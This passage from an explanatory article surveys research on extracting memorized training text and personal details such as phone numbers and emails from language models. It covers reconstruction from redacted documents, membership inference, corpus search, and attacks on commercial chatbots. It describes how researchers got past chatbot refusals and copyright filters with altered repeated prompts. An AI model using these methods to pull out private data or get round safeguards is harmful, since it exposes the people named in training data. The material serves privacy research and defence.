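The near-zero rates at low overlap are weaker evidence, because the filter also removes addresses that the model may have memorized. Most personal addresses contain the owner's name, so a prompt that names the target usually contains much of the answer. High overlap therefore shows only that the model could have guessed the address. The comparison between seen and unseen addresses avoids this problem because it keeps the high-overlap cases.

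A few extractions also succeeded at low overlap. The largest model completed one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with 0.33, and it produced a Belarusian email address that shared no characters with the prompt. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed a Lithuanian phone number with an overlap of zero. These successes are hard to explain as guesses from the digits or letters in the prompt.

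Such cases are very rare, but a large corpus could contain many of them. Two phone numbers from roughly 50,000 prompts is a rate of about 1 in 25,000. If the same rate held for a corpus with 10 million phone numbers, the model would reveal about 400 of them to someone with the right prompts. But an attacker interested in one person would almost certainly fail, and wouldn't know which people were exposed.

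Larger models might give different results, since none of the three had more than 13 billion parameters and larger models generally memorize more. Size had a clear effect in Furukawa and Oprea's tests on models trained further on their medical conversations. When the prompt included a short summary of the target's problem, this training raised the share of email addresses ranked among the top five candidates by 4.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points for a 14-billion one, but slightly lowered it for a 3-billion one.

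Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only black-box attacks, which use only the model's output, and left out highly specialised attacks on personal data. They made one greedy query per prompt and didn't add records of other people, a step that roughly doubled the extraction rate in PII-Scope. They also didn't study models that receive further training on private data.

They repeated part of the test on GPT-J and the Enron emails. Prompting with the preceding text recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95%. The average overlap was again higher for the recovered addresses (0.77) than for the rest (0.55), but the difference was smaller than for the mC4 models. Prompting with the name alone recovered addresses for 0.21% of prompts, and half of these were at general providers such as Hotmail.

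Those rates are far below the 15.6% and 2.6% in PII-Scope, although both studies used the same model and emails. They used different passages, and probably different wordings, so it isn't clear which set of rates is more typical. PII-Scope's rates for its 308 targets may not apply to everyone who appears in the Enron emails.

PII-Scope had only one target per email domain, so guessing a popular provider can't explain much of the attacks' success. An attacker who always guessed Hotmail would be right about one person at most. But the exact text before an email address often includes a signature, and one example prompt in the paper gives the target's job title, employer, phone number and fax number. With that information, a model could guess a company email address it had never seen.

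Another test in PII-Scope suggests that many successes don't depend on the model having trained on the text the attacker is trying to extract. It compared two versions of LLaMA-7B, one trained further on the Enron emails and the other on a copy from which software had removed personal details. Using the person's name and 256 queries, the attack recovered 30.2% of addresses from the first version and 17.2% from the second. Some of the 17.2% may be guesses, but the software may also have missed some addresses, and the model may have seen others in its original training.

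### A redacted copy of the target document

An attacker may have a document with the personal details removed, while the model trained on the full version. A redacted copy of a public web page helps only if the attacker can't find the original, which an old crawl may still contain. Redacted copies are more useful against models trained further on private text, such as customer emails or health records, if the owner has released a redacted version.

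This is the reconstruction attack that Lukas and colleagues defined. A simple version has the model continue the text before the missing detail. In the redacted copy of Marta Quillon's email, the prompt would have to start after the previous mask, which leaves only "Tel." This version also ignores any text after the number.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, use the whole redacted document instead. They instruct the model to copy it out with every mask filled in, then use software to pick out the names, places or numbers the model supplied. They repeat this 40 times for each missing detail to collect candidates. They then put each candidate into the text and choose the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, usually after adjusting for the probability the original model assigns it.

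The tests used models trained for three passes over one of three collections: European court judgments, Enron emails, or synthetic texts from a privacy competition. The table gives the share of details for which the attack's final answer was correct on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Court judgments | Enron emails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly for the missing detail | 6.07% | 2.55% | 10.33% |
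| Continuing the text before it | 13.51% | 19.00% | 8.30% |
| Filling in the whole document | 25.68% | 33.31% | 28.93% |

These rates count only one final answer per detail, unlike the many-query rates in PII-Scope, so the attacker doesn't have to sort through hundreds of candidates. But the attack requires the probabilities the trained model gives each token, and the adjustment requires a copy of the original model.

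Accuracy was generally higher for longer documents. For the court judgments, it rose from 23% for texts of 50 to 100 words to 35% for texts of 150 to 200 words. Places were easier to recover than people's names, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of possible places and the frequency of cities like New York. Some of the correct answers could therefore be guesses from the surrounding text.

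Guessing is an even bigger problem in the test that Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) report in *CTIGuardian*. They trained Llama 2 7B further on two sets of reports about cyberattacks and gave the attacker only a copy of each set with the sensitive items removed. Prompts made from these copies recovered between 12% and 22% of the sensitive items in each category, including about 13% of the email addresses. But an item counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere in the training reports, even if it didn't belong in the gap being filled. The highest rates were mostly for software versions and port numbers, and a model could easily name port 80, which ordinary web traffic uses, without being trained on the reports.

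Furukawa and Oprea used invented people to distinguish memorization from guessing. They had a language model extend real medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer conversations that included made-up names, addresses, cities and dates of birth. Before training on these conversations, Qwen2.5-7B couldn't have memorized which details belonged to which person, so any it got right were guesses. The increase in correct details after training shows how much the model learned from the conversations.

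The researchers compared an attacker who had only the person's name with attackers who also had keywords about the person's problem, a summary of it, background facts such as age and profession, or the full conversation with personal details removed. Another attacker knew the subject and format of the conversations but nothing else about the target. For the medical data, the table shows how often the person's city was among the attacker's 50 best candidates. The researchers left out New York and Los Angeles, which the original model suggested for almost everyone.

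| Prior knowledge, besides the name | Before training | After training | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08% | 15.74% | 4.66 |
| Keywords | 12.22% | 19.79% | 7.57 |
| Summary | 12.06% | 20.00% | 7.93 |
| Background facts | 12.39% | 20.85% | 8.45 |
| Subject and format | 7.58% | 22.30% | 14.72 |
| Redacted conversation | 8.03% | 22.63% | 14.60 |

Knowing the subject and format helped as much as having the redacted conversation. Similarly, in the PII-Scope result with invented names, text that looked like the corpus was useful even though it contained no information about the target. An attacker may therefore not need a redacted copy of the target's document if a similar document shows what the training data looks like.

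The advantage of the redacted conversation was smaller for email addresses. In the medical data, training raised the share of addresses found among the 50 best candidates by about 12 percentage points with the redacted conversation and by 8 with the name alone. In the legal data, the name alone worked slightly better, with 14.9% of addresses recovered after training, compared with 13.6% for the redacted conversation. Dates of birth were difficult to extract in every setting. The highest recovery rate was 2.6%, using the redacted medical conversation and 50 candidates.

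## How can an attacker tell recalled text from invented text?

Furukawa and Oprea could tell which of a model's 50 candidates was right because they had made up the answers. An attacker with the same 50 candidates has to check them some other way. The attacker could search for each one in the training corpus or in similar public text, or look for signs of memorization in the model's behaviour.

### Searching public text for a match

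Nasr and colleagues attacked several models whose training data was private, such as Meta's LLaMA, so they checked the output against a substitute. They combined four public corpora totaling about nine terabytes: the Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). All four contain text from Common Crawl.

To search this much text quickly, they built a suffix array, a sorted list with nine trillion entries. A program has to halve the list only about 43 times to find a string. But the list took up 45 terabytes, so the researchers split it into 32 parts and loaded them into memory one at a time.

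They again required at least 50 consecutive matching tokens, to guard against coincidence. They also excluded repetitive text, such as blank space and lists of numbers, because long stretches of it can match by chance. Marta Quillon's whole email is shorter than 50 tokens, so the 50-token minimum could miss it. An attacker who wanted only her number could search for it and check whose name appeared next to it.

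The nine-terabyte dataset missed many copies. In a sample of 494 ChatGPT outputs, it confirmed 70, while manual Google searches confirmed 150. Nasr and colleagues estimated that doubling the dataset would reveal only about 20% more memorized text. A dataset's similarity to the model's training data also mattered. RefinedWeb confirmed less ChatGPT output than the much smaller Pile did.

A low number of matches can therefore mean that the model memorized little or that the substitute corpus was a poor match for the training data. Mistral 7B produced over ten times as many distinct matching strings as Falcon 7B, a model of similar size. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of corpora alone explains such a large difference. A poor substitute corpus is an even less likely explanation for Falcon's lower count because Falcon's training data included RefinedWeb.

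### What a search costs now

Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one rented Google machine with 176 processor cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holori's *GCP c3-highmem-176 Price* listed that machine at $11.64 an hour in April 2026. Before storage, three weeks would cost about $5,900, or about $940 at the cheaper rate for capacity that Google can take back at short notice.

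Most attackers no longer need to build an index. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the suffix array with an FM-index, which keeps the text in a rearranged form that compresses well. It stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the rest when a search needs them. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, while a suffix-array index takes up several times as much space as the text.

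A search starts from the end of the query. To find "0142", the program first finds the entries that begin with "2", then those that begin with "42", "142" and finally "0142". The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not on the size of the corpus.

Anyone can use the resulting search service over the internet. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the service covers about 83 terabytes of text from the seven Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025, the Pile and DCLM. Most searches take seconds, and the service can return up to 10,000 characters on either side of a match. An attacker could look up 555-0142 and read the surrounding text without downloading a crawl.

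Xu and colleagues estimate that covering all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 1,500 such machines.

Searching a smaller archive takes very little equipment once someone has built the index. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexed more than 1.35 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive. The public version runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, with an external hard drive, according to the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*.

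### Why a public match is circular

Suppose the model writes "Marta Quillon, Facilities, Larkmoor Dental Supply, Tel. 555-0142". If the attacker finds this signature on an archived page, the number is probably real, but the attacker could have found it without the model by searching the archive for her name. If the search finds nothing, the model may have invented the number or memorized it from a source that isn't public, such as a chat log. A memorized number from such a source would be more useful to the attacker, but searching public text can't distinguish it from an invented one.

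The ChatGPT sample has the same problem. Google searches confirmed 150 of the 494 outputs as recalled text, all of it already on the web. The other 344 could include private training text, but an attacker can't tell which ones from the searches.

A match with public text can still be useful. A publisher might want evidence that a model trained on its public articles. An attacker could also use public matches to estimate how reliable a model is. Nasr and colleagues searched ChatGPT's output for personal details, and 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to include them had details that also appeared in the researchers' dataset. Based on that rate, an attacker might reasonably trust similar details that have no match. But the model could be less reliable about private details, because public ones may appear on many pages, which makes them easier to memorize.

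### Membership inference

Membership inference uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a passage was in the training data, without needing a copy of the original text. The simplest test is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the passage. Because predictable phrases such as "Kind regards" also score high, other tests compare the score with another model's or with how much the text can be compressed, as in the attack on GPT-2. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens. In Marta Quillon's signature, these would probably include the digits of her number.

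Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tests as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passage from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen passage from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested how much these scores help an attacker who has the true prefix. They used 1,000 passages from Google's extraction contest, each occurring only once in the Pile. GPT-Neo 1.3B generated 20 candidate suffixes for each prefix, and the researchers ranked them with eleven scores.

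Choosing the most probable candidate gave the right suffix for 50.8% of the passages. The best of the other ten scores raised this to 51.0%. In the same test on seven more models, no score beat plain likelihood by more than half a percentage point.

The scores were more useful for deciding whether to believe the top candidate. The best one for this compares how surprising the suffix s is to the model on its own with how surprising it is after the prefix p:

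score = log Pr(s) / log Pr(s | p)

Suppose the model gives 555-0142 a probability of one in ten million on its own and one in ten after the text of the email. The score is 7. If the text raised the probability only to one in a thousand, the score would be about 2.3.

This score separated right candidates from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.826 for likelihood. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong candidates, the score accepted 41% of the right ones, and likelihood accepted 37%.

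Al Sahili and colleagues also tested phone numbers, fine-tuning two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on Enron emails and prompting them with the text before each number. The models reproduced 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data. Likelihood separated right numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models. An attacker who had the start of Marta Quillon's email could therefore learn a good deal about whether a number was right from the likelihood such a model assigned to it.

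Knowing other records from the corpus could help a little more. The researchers trained a classifier on all the scores, using examples they had already marked as right or wrong. Its AUC on the contest passages was 0.913, compared with 0.873 for the best single score. They note that a real attacker would rarely have enough marked examples. These tests also require the probabilities of individual tokens, which a chatbot may not provide.

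### How well does it work on ordinary training text?

Membership inference is much less accurate on passages chosen at random from a corpus. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was because earlier researchers had used weak attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public corpus filtered from Common Crawl.

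This attack compares the target model with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of text, so about half of them were trained on any given passage. The attacker checks whether the target model's loss on the passage is closer to the losses of the models trained on it or to those of the rest. An ordinary attacker could hardly do this, because it requires text from the same source as the target's corpus and enough computing power to train 128 similar models.

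Even this attack reached an AUC of at most 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size. That was for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.553. Repeated training made the attack more accurate, with the AUC reaching 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter model after ten passes over the data.

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 passages that their attack most confidently identified as training data for the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were training data, but even the easiest of the 713 to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The attack had detected slight traces of training on text that the model would almost never produce.

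This may explain why Al Sahili and colleagues report much better results than Hayes and colleagues. Al Sahili's team tested text that the model had just generated from a true prefix, so the correct answers were strongly memorized passages. Hayes's team tested ordinary training text, most of which a model memorizes only weakly.

Recent work on larger models gives similar figures for ordinary text. *OLMo-Detect* tested 18 methods for telling training text from closely matched text outside the corpus, and the best had an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other kind.

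Zaree and colleagues reported far higher accuracy, with an AUC of 0.996 for their attention-based attack on Llama 2 13B, on a benchmark that separates Wikipedia articles by publication date. On such a benchmark, an attack can score well by separating newer articles from older ones, for instance by the events they mention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never consult the model, can beat published attacks on flawed benchmarks. Their benchmark compares text used before a fixed point in a model's training with text used after it, so both groups come from the same source.

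*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns passages into multiple-choice questions and reports an average AUC of 0.873 on six models, including GPT-4o. This is well above the results from matched text, and the attack needs only the model's answers. But the attacker must already have the passage. To test an uncertain phone number, the attacker would have to offer it as an option alongside invented alternatives.

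Knowing more about the model's original training data also makes membership inference more accurate, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They tried to identify text used to train Pythia 1B further. The attack worked best when the comparison model had the same design, starting weights and kind of training data as the target. The original Pythia 1B was the next best comparison model, followed by models of the same family and similar size.

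The difference was large when the further training used differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record. For text similar to Pythia's own corpus, at a moderate level of protection, the average AUC was 0.78 with the closely matched model and 0.55 with the original Pythia. The 0.55 figure comes from a simpler attack, so the comparison model may not account for the whole difference. The experiment also covers text from further training, not a large model's original corpus, for which few attackers could afford to train a close match.

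### When most outputs are invented

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms if few of the outputs are memorized. Suppose an attacker generates 1,000,000 outputs and 1% of them are memorized, similar to the share Nasr and colleagues found for open models. Suppose also that a test catches 10% of the memorized outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,000 of the 10,000 memorized outputs and 9,900 of the 990,000 others, so only about 9% of the flagged outputs are memorized.

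If m is the share of outputs that are memorized, t the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of the others that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

mt / (mt + (1 − m)f).

In this example, for half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of the invented outputs. An AUC doesn't show whether a test can keep its false positive rate that low, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones too loose to be useful.

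The table applies the formula to the best confirmation score from Al Sahili and colleagues, which accepted 41% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. These rates are assumed to stay the same in every setting.

| Share of outputs that are memorized | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The first row is close to their experiment, in which about half of the top candidates were right. True prefixes therefore help with verification as well as prompting, because a larger share of the model's answers are right before the attacker tests them. An attacker who prompts with general web text would be closer to the last two rows.

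Nasr and colleagues also tried membership inference on ChatGPT's output, using likelihood and compression, and describe its precision as high. At the lowest threshold, a web search confirmed just over 30% of the flagged outputs. But the search also confirmed about 30% of the whole sample, so this figure alone doesn't show that the test helped.

### Repeated answers and checks in the world

If a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, an attacker can estimate them roughly by asking the same question many times and counting the replies. A number with a probability of 0.3 should appear in about 30 of 100 replies. Counting has the same weakness as using the probabilities directly, because a model can repeat a likely guess as often as a memorized fact. When researchers grouped near-identical sequences from the DNA model Evo 2, fewer than one in ten groups matched the training data.

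Keeping only text that the model outputs more than once doesn't work well in an untargeted attack. More than 93% of the memorized strings that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT appeared only once in its output, so an attacker using this filter would have discarded them.

The attacker can also test a detail directly by dialling a phone number, writing to an email address or trying a password. This avoids the circularity of public matching because it works for private details too. But each check takes time and may alert the target. The result can also be ambiguous. If 555-0142 rings, the number is in use, but the attacker still doesn't know whether it belongs to Marta Quillon.

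### Text the model never saw in that form

A model can also complete a passage verbatim without having trained on that exact string. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of filtered web text. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every document and found 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

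The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the corpus that the filter missed because of small differences. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. When the researchers deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the model completed only about 1% of the passages, and more of those completions were predictable. Suffixes of 25 tokens are half the usual length, which makes predictable completions more common.

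*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this test on the model OLMo-2-1B, deleting 1,000 memorized sequences. It notes that much of the text the model had memorized was software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones in some copies and switched the case of letters in others. After further training on these copies, models could reproduce the original text, although no copy contained a long unbroken piece of it. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced one text exactly after training on copies in which every second token was random.

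An exact completion is therefore weak evidence that a particular document was in the corpus. This matters more in a copyright dispute than to someone looking for a phone number. A model is very unlikely to guess 555-0142 from general patterns, so if it links that number to Marta Quillon, it probably learned the link from some document, though not necessarily the email the attacker has in mind. If Larkmoor had that email deleted from a corpus but another message with the same signature remained, a model trained on that corpus could still complete the deleted email with her number.

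## Do such attacks work on commercial chatbots?

Researchers have extracted training text from several commercial chatbots, including almost all of two copyrighted novels from a model that Anthropic offered in 2025. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT started with no training text, and the main tests on books started with only an opening sentence or two. But the researchers needed copies of the text to check the output, and the best results came from very famous books.

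### How a chatbot differs from a base model

Most of the open models in laboratory tests are base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Companies train chatbots further to answer as an assistant, and Nasr and colleagues describe two ways this hinders an attacker. A chatbot's software marks where the assistant's turn begins, so the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the user's text. Developers also train chatbots to decline some requests, which can include requests for training data.

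Even a true prefix may then fail. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the start of a passage about the BBC and asked it to continue. The model replied that the information was incomplete, although the researchers later showed that it had memorized the passage. An attacker who pasted in Marta Quillon's email up to "Tel." might get only an offer to help with the email.

The researchers also tried prompting with short snippets of web text, which had worked on base models. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, to repeat each snippet and continue from there. Of 50 million tokens of output, only 0.02% belonged to 50-token passages they could find in public text. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably similar OpenAI model without the chat format. From this test alone, chat training seemed to have solved the problem of training-data extraction.

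### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues then found an unusual instruction that made ChatGPT stop answering as an assistant and produce web-like text, some of it copied from its training data. The instruction contained no training text. In response, ChatGPT output memorized text about 150 times as often as it had with the web snippets, and about three times as often as the base model did.

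The researchers spent $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. They estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. The output also included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a research paper and a bitcoin address.

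The replies also included personal details of dozens of people. One contained a real person's email signature with contact details, the same kind of text as Marta Quillon's. But the researchers couldn't choose whose signature they got, and all the text they confirmed was already public.

The researchers found the flaw in July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, and later researchers describe it as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI has also introduced a filter to block the repetition of protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

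### A multiple-choice test for books

The journal version of the paper by More and colleagues includes a case study on "closed-source models". The case study doesn't extract any text, and its target was Llama 2 70B, which anyone can download but whose training data Meta hasn't disclosed.

The case study builds on a test that Duarte and colleagues published in 2024. The researcher shows the model four versions of a passage from a book, the original and three paraphrases written by another model, and asks which is the original. A model that trained on the book should pick the original more often. The test set contains excerpts from 165 books, some published too late for the model to have trained on them. The results for these later books show how often the model picks the original without having seen it.

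Duarte and colleagues scored the test by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged books that really were in the training data, with recall R, the share of training books that the test flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With passages of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, the scores were 0.67, 0.65 and 0.64. When More and colleagues combined passages of different lengths, the score rose to 0.78. These scores are hard to judge without knowing what proportion of the books tested were in the training data. If half were, flagging every book would score 0.67.

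Like the Pop Quiz Attack, this test requires the complete passage, so an attacker can't use it to learn a phone number they don't already have. It can help an author who suspects that a company trained on their work.

More and colleagues argue that an attacker can query commercial models very often. In September 2024, OpenAI's cheapest paid tier cost $5 and allowed 3,500 queries a minute to GPT-3.5, or about 5 million a day. They also counted more than eight major versions of ChatGPT but didn't test their combined attack on any of them.

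### Extracting books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests through the companies' APIs in August and September 2025, without seeing the models' token probabilities.

The researchers chose 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. In earlier measurements, the open model Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized most of the 13, so the sample was biased toward successful extraction.

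For each book, the researchers split the opening sentence or two into a prefix and a suffix, then gave the model the prefix and asked it to continue the book word for word. If the reply contained at least 60% of the suffix in one unbroken run, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had automatically submitted many altered versions of it.

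The scoring counts only long copied passages. A program finds runs of words that occur in both the book and the output, joins runs separated by at most two words, and drops anything under 20 words. It then joins runs separated by at most ten words and drops anything under 100. Two 60-word runs with five changed words between them would count as 120 copied words, but a 60-word run on its own would count as nothing. If m is the number of words that remain and |B| is the length of the book in words, the score is

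near-verbatim recall = m / |B|.

The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest copied passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
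| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1's 4% still amounts to about 3,200 words.

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of George Orwell's *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, the last two of which are out of copyright. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Claude's longest copied passage from *A Game of Thrones* was 1,091 words, Grok's was 836 and Gemini's was 138, while GPT-4.1 produced none that counted. No model got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, although the book is in the same pirated collection as the others.

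The researchers also tested the four models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none could continue its opening. This makes it unlikely that the models were guessing the text of the other books from general knowledge of fiction.

All four models date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the method works on the models these companies offer now.

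### Does knowing more of the book help?

Prompting with an opening sentence was enough for some books, but supplying more of the book's text helped with GPT-4.1. In the main test, the model always refused to continue by the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the procedure with the first sentence of every chapter and tried again after refusals. This recovered more text, so the model had memorized more than it produced before refusing in the main test. The retries may account for part of the gain, because GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the identical one.

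An attacker could find the first sentence of a famous novel online. To get the first sentence of every chapter, they would probably need the book, and then they'd have little reason to extract it. In their 2025 study of open models, which Ahmed and colleagues quote, Cooper and colleagues write that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book".

The researchers also used their own copies of the books to check the output. Without a copy, an attacker would have trouble noticing when a model switches from copying text to inventing it. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters, setting and plot elements, but not the book's wording. Even Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby*, which contained 97.5% of the novel, repeated long stretches.

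Both problems would be worse for a private document. An attacker couldn't find the opening line of Marta Quillon's email in a published list of first lines, and would have no copy of the email to compare with the reply. The email also appears in far fewer places than *Harry Potter*, so the model is much less likely to have memorized it. The study doesn't test this kind of text.

### Refusals and output filters

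A commercial chatbot's model may refuse to output copied text because its developer trained it to, or separate software may check the reply and withhold it. A user can't always tell which happened.

Gemini seemed to have a filter of the second kind. After repeated requests to continue, it began returning empty replies with a link to documentation about the recitation of copyrighted material. Claude refused when asked for longer pieces of text. The researchers found settings that avoided both obstacles, and then often made hundreds of requests without running into another one. Grok refused only once in the main tests, on the 24th request to continue *1984*.

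These safeguards reduced how much the attacks extracted, most clearly with GPT-4.1. But a refusal doesn't remove anything from the model, and someone may later find a way around it. More and colleagues suggest further defences, such as limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious prompts and rephrasing replies, though they expect a determined attacker to get past some of these.

A filter that compares replies with known books and articles wouldn't catch the phone number in Marta Quillon's signature. To block it, a developer would need to filter phone numbers in general, including those of shops and hospitals that users ask for every day.

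Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. On December 9, after the 90-day waiting period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### The New York Times's prompts

The same issue has also come up in court, though over copyright rather than privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. To show that OpenAI's models had memorized its journalism, the newspaper used prompts that contained parts of its own articles. It was essentially running the laboratory test with true prefixes on text it owned.

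OpenAI objected in February 2024 that the New York Times had manipulated prompts to force the model to repeat articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls this a misuse of the company's products and "not how people use ChatGPT".

Both sides can be right. If a model reproduces the rest of an article from its opening paragraphs, it has memorized the article, no matter who supplied them. But a reader who has those paragraphs can often get the rest without a chatbot, so the test doesn't show that people use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper.

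Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining regurgitation* that litigation relies on discoverable memorization, while security research relies on extractable memorization. The Times's prompts fit this description of litigation, but the court has since received records of what ordinary users typed and what ChatGPT replied, which are a different kind of evidence.

### How often do users receive copied text?

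In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search them for material involving the publishers instead, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim repetition in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long.

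At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would include about 1,200 with copied passages. Most of the users presumably weren't trying to extract training data, so the rate is weak evidence of what an attacker could get.

Both sides also ran their own tests. The figures in the table all come from OpenAI's brief, as PPC Land reports it.

| Test | Size | Copied text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prompts about randomly chosen works | 710 works, over 68,000 replies | None |
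| OpenAI, prompts designed to extract text | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of each work on average |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Part of fewer than 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |

OpenAI contrasts the last figure with the 16% that experts extracted in the Google Books case, in which an appeals court ruled for Google. It also points out that the publishers' experts used non-public models and settings that the ordinary chatbot doesn't offer. But the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If their experts tested all of them, 2.6% would be about 280,000 articles.

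OpenAI's filter makes the counts harder to interpret, because counts from conversations after its introduction would partly reflect how well the filter works, not just how much the model has memorized. Bloomberg Law reports that in March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced the filter.

The experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases of copying in 108 million conversations, presumably the total for both sets of logs. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. The expert was responding to a claim that ChatGPT hides where its text comes from, but the finding also suggests that users rarely came across an article they couldn't identify.

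Copied text in a chatbot's reply doesn't always come from its training data. Many chatbots can search the web and quote a page they have just opened, and Rijo notes that the result looks identical to memorized text. ChatGPT has had such a feature since 2023. If it gave an attacker Marta Quillon's number, it might have found the number on Larkmoor's website. Tests of memorization therefore have to rule out web access.

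### What the publishers could learn about the corpus

The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to establish what a secret corpus contains, even for the owners of the text. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works were in the training data. OpenAI argues there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million.

Some of the articles may have come from Common Crawl, which OpenAI used from GPT-3 onward, but the archive doesn't reliably show which ones. OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also obtained a licensed collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, but denies using it to fine-tune GPT-3.

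In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. They say their claims about ChatGPT's output can't go forward until the court decides that motion, so for now they are asking for a ruling on output against Microsoft only.

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein in September 2026 to decide central parts of the case without a trial. He had not ruled by November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

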